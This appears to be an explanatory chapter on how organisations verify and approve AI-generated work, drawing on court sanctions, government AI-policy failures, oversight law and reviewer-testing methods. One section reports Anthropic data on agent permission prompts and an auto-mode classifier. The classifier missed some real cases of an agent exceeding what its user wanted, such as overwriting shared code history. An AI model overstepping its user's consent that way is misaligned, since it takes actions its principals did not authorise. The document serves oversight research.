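The licensing officer sent the summary back because it listed three failed inspections and the file contained two. Suppose the corrected page recommends a second written warning and another inspection, and the officer has checked the changed sentences against the file. The page is ready to use, but nobody has approved it yet, because approval is the decision to use it.

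The approver must first establish who has the authority to decide. At this office a senior licensing officer may issue warnings, but only a committee may suspend a licence, so a suspension signed by the senior officer would be invalid however thoroughly it had been checked. The approver must also know which version they are approving, what people may do with it, and which of its claims someone has verified. They should then set any conditions and an expiry date, because the facts can change. If the owner finishes the repairs in June, nobody should still be able to send the warning the office approved in May.

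### Release, action and general use

Approving a document's release lets other people read it. The senior officer could release the corrected summary to the committee without deciding anything about the licence. Sending the warning letter affects the owner and needs its own decision, since evidence that is good enough for a discussion may not justify a penalty. If the page is marked only "approved", a colleague could easily mistake permission to circulate it for permission to send the letter.

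Approving an AI tool for general use is different again, because it happens before the document exists. The office may have tested the tool on old files and looked into the supplier's security, but nobody could have checked the number of failed inspections in a file that hadn't arrived.

The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 treats approving the use of AI separately from verifying its output. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use locally approved AI tools. It also recommends that users independently verify everything the tools produce, and reminds those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the resulting work.

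### What to write down

The table compares a bare approval of the licensing decision with one that somebody else could check.

| What the record should settle | Bare record | Sound record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Reviewed and approved" | Send the owner a second written warning and inspect again; no suspension |
| Authority | R. Patel | R. Patel, senior licensing officer, who may issue warnings but not suspensions |
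| Version | Not stated | Summary, version 3; warning letter, version 2 |
| Permitted use | Not stated | Send the letter to the owner; keep the summary inside the office |
| Verified evidence | Not stated | J. Morris, 11 May: two failures and one pass (pages 5–16); threshold of three (current rule); all inspections within the period; owner received the first warning (pages 18 and 21) |
| Known gaps | Not stated | A plumber has billed for work (page 27), but nobody has confirmed the repairs |
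| Conditions | Not stated | Book the new inspection before sending the letter |
| Date and expiry | 12 May | 12 May; ends on 26 May, or earlier if the office receives new evidence about the repairs |

The bare record would look the same if it appeared under the original page, which had a false count and recommended suspension. The sound record takes a few minutes longer to write, and the verifier has already written most of it. For a short internal note, a name, a version and a permitted use would be enough.

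Hopkins wants approval tied to a specific version so that any later change is visible. A version number does this only if nobody can change the file and keep the number. An office can lock the file or record its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. Whoever sends the letter then recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. Better still, the office's system can send the approved file automatically, so that nobody has to pick an attachment from a folder of drafts.

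### Relying on someone else's verification

One person can reasonably verify and approve a routine renewal. Having two people is safer for a suspension, especially if the verifier also wrote the summary or proposed the outcome. Someone who has spent an hour building a case for suspension is poorly placed to judge whether it is strong enough.

An approver who reads the verifier's notes can catch missing authority, an outdated version or an important claim that the verifier skipped, but isn't expected to repeat the verification. Reading the notes therefore doesn't provide the benefit of a second independent check. Suppose, as before, that a careful check finds 90% of errors. One check would leave 10% of them, and a second check by another person, done independently and finding 90% of the remainder, would leave only 1%.

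They can do this by asking the verifier a few questions:

- Which version did you check, and has anyone changed it since?
- What did you open for each important claim?
- What didn't match, and how did the page change as a result?
- What did you leave unchecked?
- Which claim are you least sure of?

The approver should then open the source for one claim, preferably the one that matters most to the decision. In the licensing case, that means turning to the last page of three inspection reports, which takes about two minutes. This won't find every error, but it will often expose a verifier who never opened the file. If the answers are vague, the approver should send the page back to the verifier. At West Midlands Police, the senior approver could have asked whether all the material in the report had passed through the force's intelligence structure.

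Separating approval from verification takes time. If each approval takes five minutes, an office with 200 summaries a month spends about 17 hours on approvals, in addition to 27 hours on verification. Having the approver repeat the verification would add another 27 hours. Hopkins points out that where safe use of AI depends on a few experienced staff, their expertise is part of the safeguard. An organisation that gives them more to check, or loses some of them, weakens the safeguard even if its risk register still lists "human review".

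### The lawyer who filed the wrong draft

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dismissed the petition described earlier on 30 June 2026 and ordered the lawyer to explain its false citations. He replied that he had corrected the AI's draft, as he normally does, but then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed that.

If that is true, he edited a document containing the false citations he had already removed, and didn't notice that they were back. He promised to check in future that he has the right draft before filing. That relies on the same person paying the same kind of attention, so comparing the file's hash with the one recorded after the citation check would be more dependable.

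The judges treated his story as an allegation and held that, even if true, it did not excuse him from verifying the petition he filed. On 12 August they referred him to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

Filing the right version wouldn't have saved the petition either. The lawyer gave the court the revised draft that he said he had meant to file, and it cited none of the decisions showing that the court had no jurisdiction, a point settled since at least 1979. An approver might have exposed the omission by asking what the other side's best authority was.

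### Two court orders that skipped their own review

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that staff had prepared with the help of AI. The orders contained misquotes and references to parties who weren't in the cases, according to FedScoop. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for an explanation, and the judges replied in October through the courts' administrative office.

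Judge Henry Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. MeriTalk reports that the order paused enforcement of a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Judge Julien Neals (2025), in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case. His chambers banned such use, but he had told staff only verbally.

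Both judges wrote that draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, but that in these cases an early draft had reached the docket, the court's official record, without that review. Neither explained who had posted the draft or whether he had seen it himself. By their accounts, the failure was the release of unreviewed drafts rather than careless reading by an approver. Anyone reading the docket would have taken the drafts for finished decisions. Wingate's order stayed there for three days and Neals's for at least 22.

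Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. The copies make it easy for a judge to rely on someone else's verification, because he can turn from a sentence to its source in seconds. Neals put his AI policy in writing and strengthened his review process.

These are sensible changes, but both chambers already had several levels of review and the drafts bypassed them all. Another level will stop a stray draft only if nobody can post an order without proof that it passed review. The person who posts it could, for example, refuse any file that doesn't match an approval record. Neither judge describes a check at that point.

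The judges also kept the flawed orders out of public view so that nobody would cite them, although Grassley had asked them to put the originals back on the docket. A bad version should be taken out of use, but people who relied on it may need to see what it contained. The clerks' offices kept copies, and Wingate's original is still attached to a motion in the case. An office that withdraws a letter should likewise keep a copy, mark it as withdrawn and record what replaced it.

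### Who approved South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy that cited works that don't exist. The notice at the front of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) gives the date of Cabinet's approval as 25 March 2026, combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April, and the department's acting director-general signed the foreword.

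Cabinet had approved the draft only for public comment. That limited the damage, because the government could withdraw the draft before anyone had to follow it.

The draft had 67 references. The news outlet News24 found that at least six were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Malatsi announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification".

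A month later the department's director-general told a parliamentary committee that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed during drafting. She also pointed to a translated document from Chile as the origin of the references, but did not confirm that the false ones came from it. The suspensions were precautionary and not a finding of guilt.

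Committee members asked how the references had survived drafting, internal review and approval, and whether two officials could account for all of that. Malatsi conceded that "we have both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He also argued that institutions shouldn't depend on staff to disclose their use of AI when they could check what staff submit.

He is right about that. Nobody would expect Cabinet ministers to look up 67 references, but at five minutes each, one official could have done it in less than six hours. Cabinet's papers would then have needed only one line naming the person who had looked up every reference and giving the date. Anyone who hadn't done the work would have had to lie to write that line, whereas officials could pass the draft along without claiming that anyone had checked it.

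Withdrawing the draft also took time. Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal was announced only on 5 June, and ITWeb reports that the formal notice was dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. An approval record could avoid such a delay by naming who may cancel the approval. The department had told Parliament that it aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has since promised one by March.

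Four days after Malatsi's announcement, the Department of Home Affairs suspended an official over fabricated references in an immigration white paper that Cabinet had also approved, and said it would suspend another. According to iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found*, an early review suggested that someone had added the references after writing the text, which didn't cite them. If the references were added after Cabinet's decision, ministers never approved the reference list. The department plans to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

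### When an AI agent asks for permission

AI agents can ask a person to approve each step of a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked by default before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user sees the proposed command and allows or refuses it, but may not be able to tell from the command what it will affect. A command to delete a database can look much the same whether the database is a test copy or one that the whole company uses.

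Users nearly always approve the actions Claude Code asks to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) puts the approval rate at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. Both figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own product, so users of other agents may behave differently.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a specially built coding environment. Partway through each session, it changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

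This fits the idea that each routine request makes users less careful with the next one, because they learn that the answer is always yes. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which could have made them less cautious than people at work.

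Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which replaced approval of each step with a general approval that had no time limit.

### Fewer approvals or one at every step

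Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for many users. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious.

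The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

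A careful user who approves every step would see the overwrite before it happened, while one who had approved only a general plan might not. But the experiment suggests that few users stay careful enough for step-by-step approval to work.

Users seem more willing to object to a plan than to an individual request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. But many of the users who rejected plans may have wanted a different design, so the 39% isn't evidence that people spot dangers in plans.

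Asking for approval less often wouldn't be enough, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to include what the action will affect and whether people can undo it, though Anthropic didn't test whether fuller requests would help. On this evidence, it is probably best to make a few detailed requests before actions that are serious or hard to undo, and to set automatic limits on everything else. Approval at every step makes sense when there are only a few steps and each could do real harm.

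Suppose the licensing office used an agent that made 40 requests per case, most of them to open a page or save a draft. The office could give it standing permission to read only that case's file and save drafts in one folder, and block everything else. A person would then approve only the two steps that affect the owner: changing the licence's status and sending the letter. The request to send the letter should show the recipient, the exact version of the letter, and the verified claims with links to the file.

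Each letter would still need its own approval, because each affects a different owner and is based on different facts. Approving all of a month's letters at once could save the office most of the 17 hours, but that single approval would also have covered the suspension based on the false count.

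## What laws and official policies require

Oregon, the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have rules on how people must check or control AI output. None of these rules requires an approval record as full as the one for the licensing decision, and several don't make clear whether anyone has to open the file. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because ministers and agency heads decided cases from staff summaries decades before AI systems could write them.

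### Oregon uses one name for all three acts

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page document issued in June under the state's AI policy, sets out what counts as "human review". A responsible person must confirm that the facts are right and that the output suits its use, and must be "willing to stand behind" it. The first requirement is verification and the second is suitability review. The third is close to approval, since the document adds that human review includes approving the content for release.

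For low-risk uses, meaning internal work that doesn't affect anyone's rights, the reviewer has to "scan the output and verify critical facts that would cause harm if wrong". For this check, the document lists names, dates, amounts, thresholds, citations, and any conclusions or recommendations. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it doesn't fit the definition, because a reviewer who has checked four of 12 claims can't confirm that the whole output is correct. The document doesn't specify what to verify the facts against, although it states that a well-designed AI system will provide citations and traceable sources.

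Oregon's document leaves agencies to work out the more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards that higher-risk uses need, so its most specific instructions cover lower-risk uses, which need them least. A licence suspension would presumably count as a higher-risk use.

Agencies must write down what reviewers have to check, who may review and who gives final approval. A log of the reviews is optional. In many cases an existing step, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, is enough. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." An officer could say that sincerely without having opened the file, because it is about accepting blame. Accepting blame also wouldn't prevent a business owner from losing a licence because of an error.

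### The EU requires systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text of *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

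These duties make review, verification and approval possible but don't require any of them. An overseer with good training, a clear display and an override button could still accept every recommendation without checking any of them against the evidence.

Awareness is also hard to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with such requirements. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific ones. An inspector can confirm that staff took a course on automation bias. But when an officer agreed with the system, the inspector may not be able to tell whether the officer was biased or thought the system was right, especially if nobody knows the correct answer.

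Article 14(5) of the Act sets a much more definite rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people.

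Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match but doesn't specify what they have to look at. If both compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph, they could easily make the same mistake. Finding out where the person was at the time would be a more independent check. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

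None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 14.

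### When the EU lets publishers leave off the label

Article 50(4) of the same Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated. It can leave off the label if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

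The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking spelling or grammar doesn't count. Editorial control means a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including fact-checking and the trustworthiness of sources. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

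The exemption clearly requires approval and more than a quick read, but it is less clear whether it requires verification. The Commission mentions fact-checking when it describes editorial control. However, a publisher can rely on human review instead, and the Commission gives academic peer review as one example. Peer reviewers examine a paper's substance, but they often don't check its data against the original records. A publisher could probably meet the review requirement by having an expert read the text closely without opening any of its sources.

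The approval covers only the text that the reviewer saw. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's guidelines mean that any material AI intervention after sign-off removes the exemption. If an editor approves a report and a colleague then asks an AI system to rewrite the summary, the report needs another review or a label.

The rule covers only published text. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treats text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, so the rule does not apply to an internal case summary. A publisher that skips the review can still comply by adding the label, even if the text is wrong.

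### The UK asks whether a person had real influence

UK data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

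The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations saying what does and doesn't count. The fullest explanation comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published for consultation in March, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
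- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The organisation has to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot-checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

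Most of these criteria concern the power to approve or refuse, and only the last comes close to verification. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The manager makes a real decision, but the example doesn't include anyone checking that the clock was right.

It is harder to say whether a licensing officer who reads only the AI summary has done enough. Suppose the owner is a sole trader, so the file contains personal data, and the officer has read the reasons for the recommendation and has the authority to refuse it. The answer depends on whether the summary counts as the relevant data or only as the system's output, which the draft doesn't settle. An officer who opened the inspection reports would be much more likely to have done enough.

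Most employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, said that their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making some of the decisions. In one case study, a manager could see every candidate's score and answers but only glanced at them before rejecting candidates with a "red" score. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A strong candidate in the same competition could have had a proper human decision.

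Rubber-stamping of this kind isn't necessarily illegal. With some restrictions, for instance on the use of health data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person affected about it and lets them make representations, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. But an organisation that wrongly counts a click as human involvement may not offer these safeguards, leaving a rejected candidate with neither a human decision nor a way to ask for one.

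The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would pass this test even if the official approved every decision without reading it, because the official would still have had the opportunity.

The ICO's draft may change, and its guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes that code as forthcoming.

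### California asks the officer to attest that the facts are true

California's SB 524, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to explicitly requiring verification. It requires each law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly with AI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, every such report must name the AI program, state that AI helped write it, and be signed by the person who prepared it.

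By signing, the officer attests to having reviewed what the report says and vouches that its facts are "true and correct". The attestation covers every fact in the report, including the minor ones that a reviewer could skip under Oregon's low-risk rule.

SB 524 requires the officer to review the report but doesn't specify how to check whether the facts are true. It doesn't mention watching the footage from which the AI system drafted the report. An officer who was at the scene can confirm much of the report from memory, but would need the recording to attest honestly to a remark that a witness made to the officer's colleague in another room.

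The agency must keep the AI system's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it analysed. A defence lawyer who obtained the draft could see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing, the lawyer could not tell from the draft alone whether the officer had found it accurate or had not checked it.

The law also applies only to AI systems that draft a narrative from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or from an officer's dictated report. It might well not cover an officer who typed a few notes into a general chatbot. It also would not cover a web search like the one in the West Midlands case if the officer then wrote the report by hand.

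*AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a briefing for elected US prosecutors, describes a warning from the prosecutors' office in King County, Washington. Officers who certify an AI-generated report containing factual errors could end up on the office's Brady list, which tracks officers whose testimony can't be relied on. The office also said that such an officer would have no way to show that the error was an oversight and not a deliberate lie.

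### What courts have said about deciding from a summary

Officials have long relied on other people to read material for them, and judges have had to decide when that is acceptable. Three lines of Australian and US cases are particularly useful here, although none involved AI.

In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had decided to grant land in the Northern Territory for the benefit of its traditional Aboriginal owners. The law required him to consider how the grant would harm other people. A mining company had told the government that the official report on the land claim understated the harm to its uranium interests, but the department's brief to the minister left this out. The High Court of Australia held that a minister may rely on a summary and doesn't have to read all the papers. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister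 is legally bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it, even if he didn't know about it, and the decision is unlawful.

The holding covers only matters that the law obliges the decision-maker to consider, and it doesn't cover trivial omissions. Courts also let the decision-maker decide how much weight a fact deserves. If the licensing rules required the authority to consider the owner's reply, a summary that left it out could make a suspension unlawful. Whether leaving out the plumber's invoice would have the same effect is more open to argument. It is hard to see why a court would be more forgiving because an AI system had written the summary, but *Peko-Wallsend* doesn't decide the point.

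In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court held that a minister deciding whether to restore a visa could rely on the department's summary of what the visa holder had said, without reading the original submissions, provided that the summary was full and accurate. If the summary is wrong, the decision may be overturned, so the minister has a strong reason to make sure that somebody has checked it.

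In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court set aside a minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas. The minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, and the court concluded that this wasn't long enough for the "active intellectual process" that the law required.

The court didn't set a minimum time. The time needed depends on the length and difficulty of the material, and 43 minutes would be generous for a routine renewal. Later, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court warned judges not to use phrases such as "active intellectual process" to remake the decision themselves. Timing is also better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was adequate, since a reviewer may have spent a long time on the wording.

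The US cases began with a dispute over maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. The businesses affected claimed that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the charges without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this, if true, would breach their right to a full hearing. "The one who decides must hear", the court wrote, although it accepted that subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence. The duty came from a statute that required a full hearing, so it doesn't extend to every decision an agency makes.

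Later rulings made that duty hard to enforce. The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record, read the businesses' written arguments and discussed the case with his staff. In 1938 the court declined to examine how he had reached his decision, but struck down the charges because the businesses had had no fair chance to answer the government's case. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) it went further and said that nobody should have questioned him about how he studied the record or consulted his subordinates. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) later recognised exceptions, such as a strong showing of bad faith.

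A US official can have a duty to consider the evidence, yet almost nobody is allowed to question them about whether they did. Someone challenging the decision has to rely on the documents, and may find little there if they contain only a summary and a signature.

### Lawyers must check what they file

Lawyers can rely less on a summary, because they vouch to the court for what they file. The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which the Divisional Court heard together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools.

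The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI-assisted research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. This is a duty of verification, and it falls on whoever puts the material forward, who can't rely on a colleague's or client's assurance instead.

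*Ayinde* concerned false citations, which anyone with access to a law library or legal database can check. Its reasoning extends naturally to real cases that don't support the sentences citing them, but the judges didn't set out a method for checking this or say what record a lawyer should keep. They said that guidance alone was not enough, that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical and effective measures, and that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so. This moves part of the duty from the person who signs the work to the people who organise it.

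### Whether a signature should be enough

Oregon treats a sign-off by a responsible person as sufficient for much of its work. Signing off takes little effort, makes clear who is answerable, and gives that person a reason to look for mistakes. An agency that used AI for thousands of minor emails would also gain little from detailed rules about checking them.

Other bodies want evidence of what the reviewer did. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) argues that adding a human doesn't by itself ensure better results and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it suggests presuming that the decision is automated and organising oversight accordingly. The document is policy advice and says it isn't offering a legal interpretation. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, expects organisations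 to log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

The rules differ considerably in the records they require.

| Rule | Act it demands | Of whom | Record it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, low-risk uses | Verification of critical facts, and approval | The responsible reviewer | Often just the existing sign-off |
| EU, Article 14(1)–(4) | None of the three directly | Mainly the provider, which must make oversight possible | None in Article 14 |
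| EU, Article 14(5) | Verification of a biometric match | Two people working for the deployer | Their identities, in the system's logs |
| EU, Article 50(4) exemption | Review of the substance, and approval | The organisation that publishes the text | None in the Commission's short explanation |
| UK, draft guidance | A decision over which a person has real influence | Whoever takes the decision | How that person took part |
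| California, SB 524 | Verification and approval | The person who prepared the report | Signature, first AI draft and audit trail |

Even the more detailed records in this table don't show which claims somebody checked. The EU's logs will include the names of the two people who confirmed a match, but not what they compared. An override log records disagreements but omits the claims that a reviewer looked up and found correct. An empty log may therefore mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

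Relying on a signature is most justified when the signer would suffer from a mistake and soon find out about it. It is much less justified for decisions like a licence suspension, where the owner bears most of the loss and may not know that a summary was wrong. For those decisions, the rules should require a short record of the consequential claims and the evidence the reviewer checked them against. Writing down the licensing officer's four checks would add little to the time they already take.

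A dishonest or hurried officer could still invent the entries, but anyone with the file could check them. If a certified police report contained an error, an honest officer could also use notes showing which statements they had compared with the footage as evidence that the error was an oversight.

California already requires agencies to keep an audit trail that identifies the footage behind each AI-assisted report. With a small change to that requirement, agencies could also record which parts of the footage the officer played before signing and which statements in the report those parts support.

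## Testing whether the checks take place and work

A log of the footage an officer played would show that the officer opened the recording, but not that they compared it with the report. Most records of reviewers' work are similarly indirect. Each kind of evidence can mislead, so an organisation needs several kinds to find out whether reviewers check claims and catch errors.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
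|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Who approved which version, and when | An officer who checked nothing leaves the same entry as one who checked everything |
| Time spent | That a review was too short for the reading it required | The officer may have spent a long review on the wording, or at lunch |
| Sources opened | That the officer had the evidence on screen | Opening a file isn't comparing it with a claim, and paper files leave no trace |
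| Corrections made | That the officer noticed something | A low rate may mean good drafts or inattentive officers |
| Rejection rate | That officers are willing to refuse a draft | They may be rejecting drafts for their style |
| Independent recheck | How many errors remain after approval | The sample may be small, or the second checker may repeat the first one's mistake |

### Logs and reading times

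Axon's police-report software, Draft One, shows how little a log may contain. After investigating police records and Axon's manuals, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft, signed an acknowledgement or changed the settings. The software didn't keep the AI's first draft, so nobody could see what the officer had changed. EFF opposes police use of this technology, but its account of the logs largely matches the manuals.

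Some of this has changed. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a report that lists use of the software across a whole department, and a setting, off by default, that keeps the AI's first draft.

The signature also doesn't record every use of Draft One. Before submitting a report, an officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail. But where a department keeps its reports in another company's system, officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before Draft One prompts them to sign.

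Anyone counting how often officers open the evidence should first check that the officers have permission to open it. According to Axon's guide, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the video unless an administrator allows it. Without that permission, they can't compare a draft with the recording.

Reading time can rule out some claims about a review. If the 30-page licensing file contains 12,000 words and the officer reads 250 words a minute, reading the whole file takes 48 minutes. An officer who approves the suspension four minutes after opening the case has had time to read about 1,000 words, or two and a half pages, so they can't have read the whole file in that sitting.

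The manager should still ask the officer before concluding that the check was inadequate, since the officer may have read the file on paper the day before. Four minutes could also be enough for a routine renewal, where the officer reads the one-page summary and looks up a single claim. If the office made 48 minutes a target, some officers would just leave the file open that long.

Police departments disagree about whether Draft One saves time. According to Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*, the police in Arvada, Colorado, said it had made report writing 50 to 60% more efficient, while Anchorage's police found no significant saving in a 90-day trial. Neither result shows how carefully officers checked the drafts. Skipping a check saves time, so a department that judges the software only by time saved will count the skipped check as a success.

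### What officers correct and reject

Departments can set Draft One to require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words in a draft, or only to warn those who change fewer. Axon counts moving or deleting words as changes, as well as typing details into the blanks that the software leaves for the officer. At the lowest setting, an officer could therefore reach the required 40 words in a 400-word draft without checking anything the AI wrote. The requirement also forces officers to alter accurate drafts.

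The kinds of errors officers correct are better evidence of checking than the amount of text they change. Westword watched an Arvada officer use Draft One after a staged call about a stolen car. He corrected "bank pen" to "vape pen" and the caller's name from "Martinez" to "Martines". A careful reader might have questioned "bank pen" from the text alone. But "Martinez" looks normal, so the officer must have remembered the spelling or looked it up. Corrections like that are good evidence of verification. This one doesn't show what happens on an ordinary shift, because the officer had just taken the call himself and a reporter was watching.

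Records of rejected drafts should also include the reasons for rejection. *Generative Suspicion*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, lists some of the problems that Axon's survey asks officers to report, including false statements, incorrect timelines, vague wording and irrelevant details. A department that counted the first two separately from the others would learn something about accuracy. If it had only a total, it could mistake complaints about style for evidence of careful checking.

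Managers can also ask reviewers how they checked the work. Resch relays questions that law professor Andrew Ferguson suggests for cross-examining officers, such as how long they spent comparing the draft with the recording and where they noted the discrepancies. The answers are easier to verify with a saved first draft and a log of the recordings the officer opened.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

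A seeded error is a mistake that someone deliberately places in a piece of work to test whether reviewers find it. It helps explain a low correction rate, because the organisation knows the work contained at least one mistake.

Suppose the licensing office puts 20 errors into a batch of summaries and its officers catch 12 of them, or 60%. They also find 9 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 9 are 60% of the total:

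9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which they missed 6.

This is a rough estimate. A true catch rate between about 39% and 78% could plausibly produce 12 catches out of 20, so the officers may have missed between about 3 and 14 real errors. The method also assumes that the seeded errors were as hard to find as the real ones. If the real errors were harder and the officers caught only 30% of them, there were 30 real errors and the officers missed 21.

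The estimate is useless if the seeded errors are very easy to spot. The officers might catch all 20, and the same calculation would then suggest that they had found every real error too.

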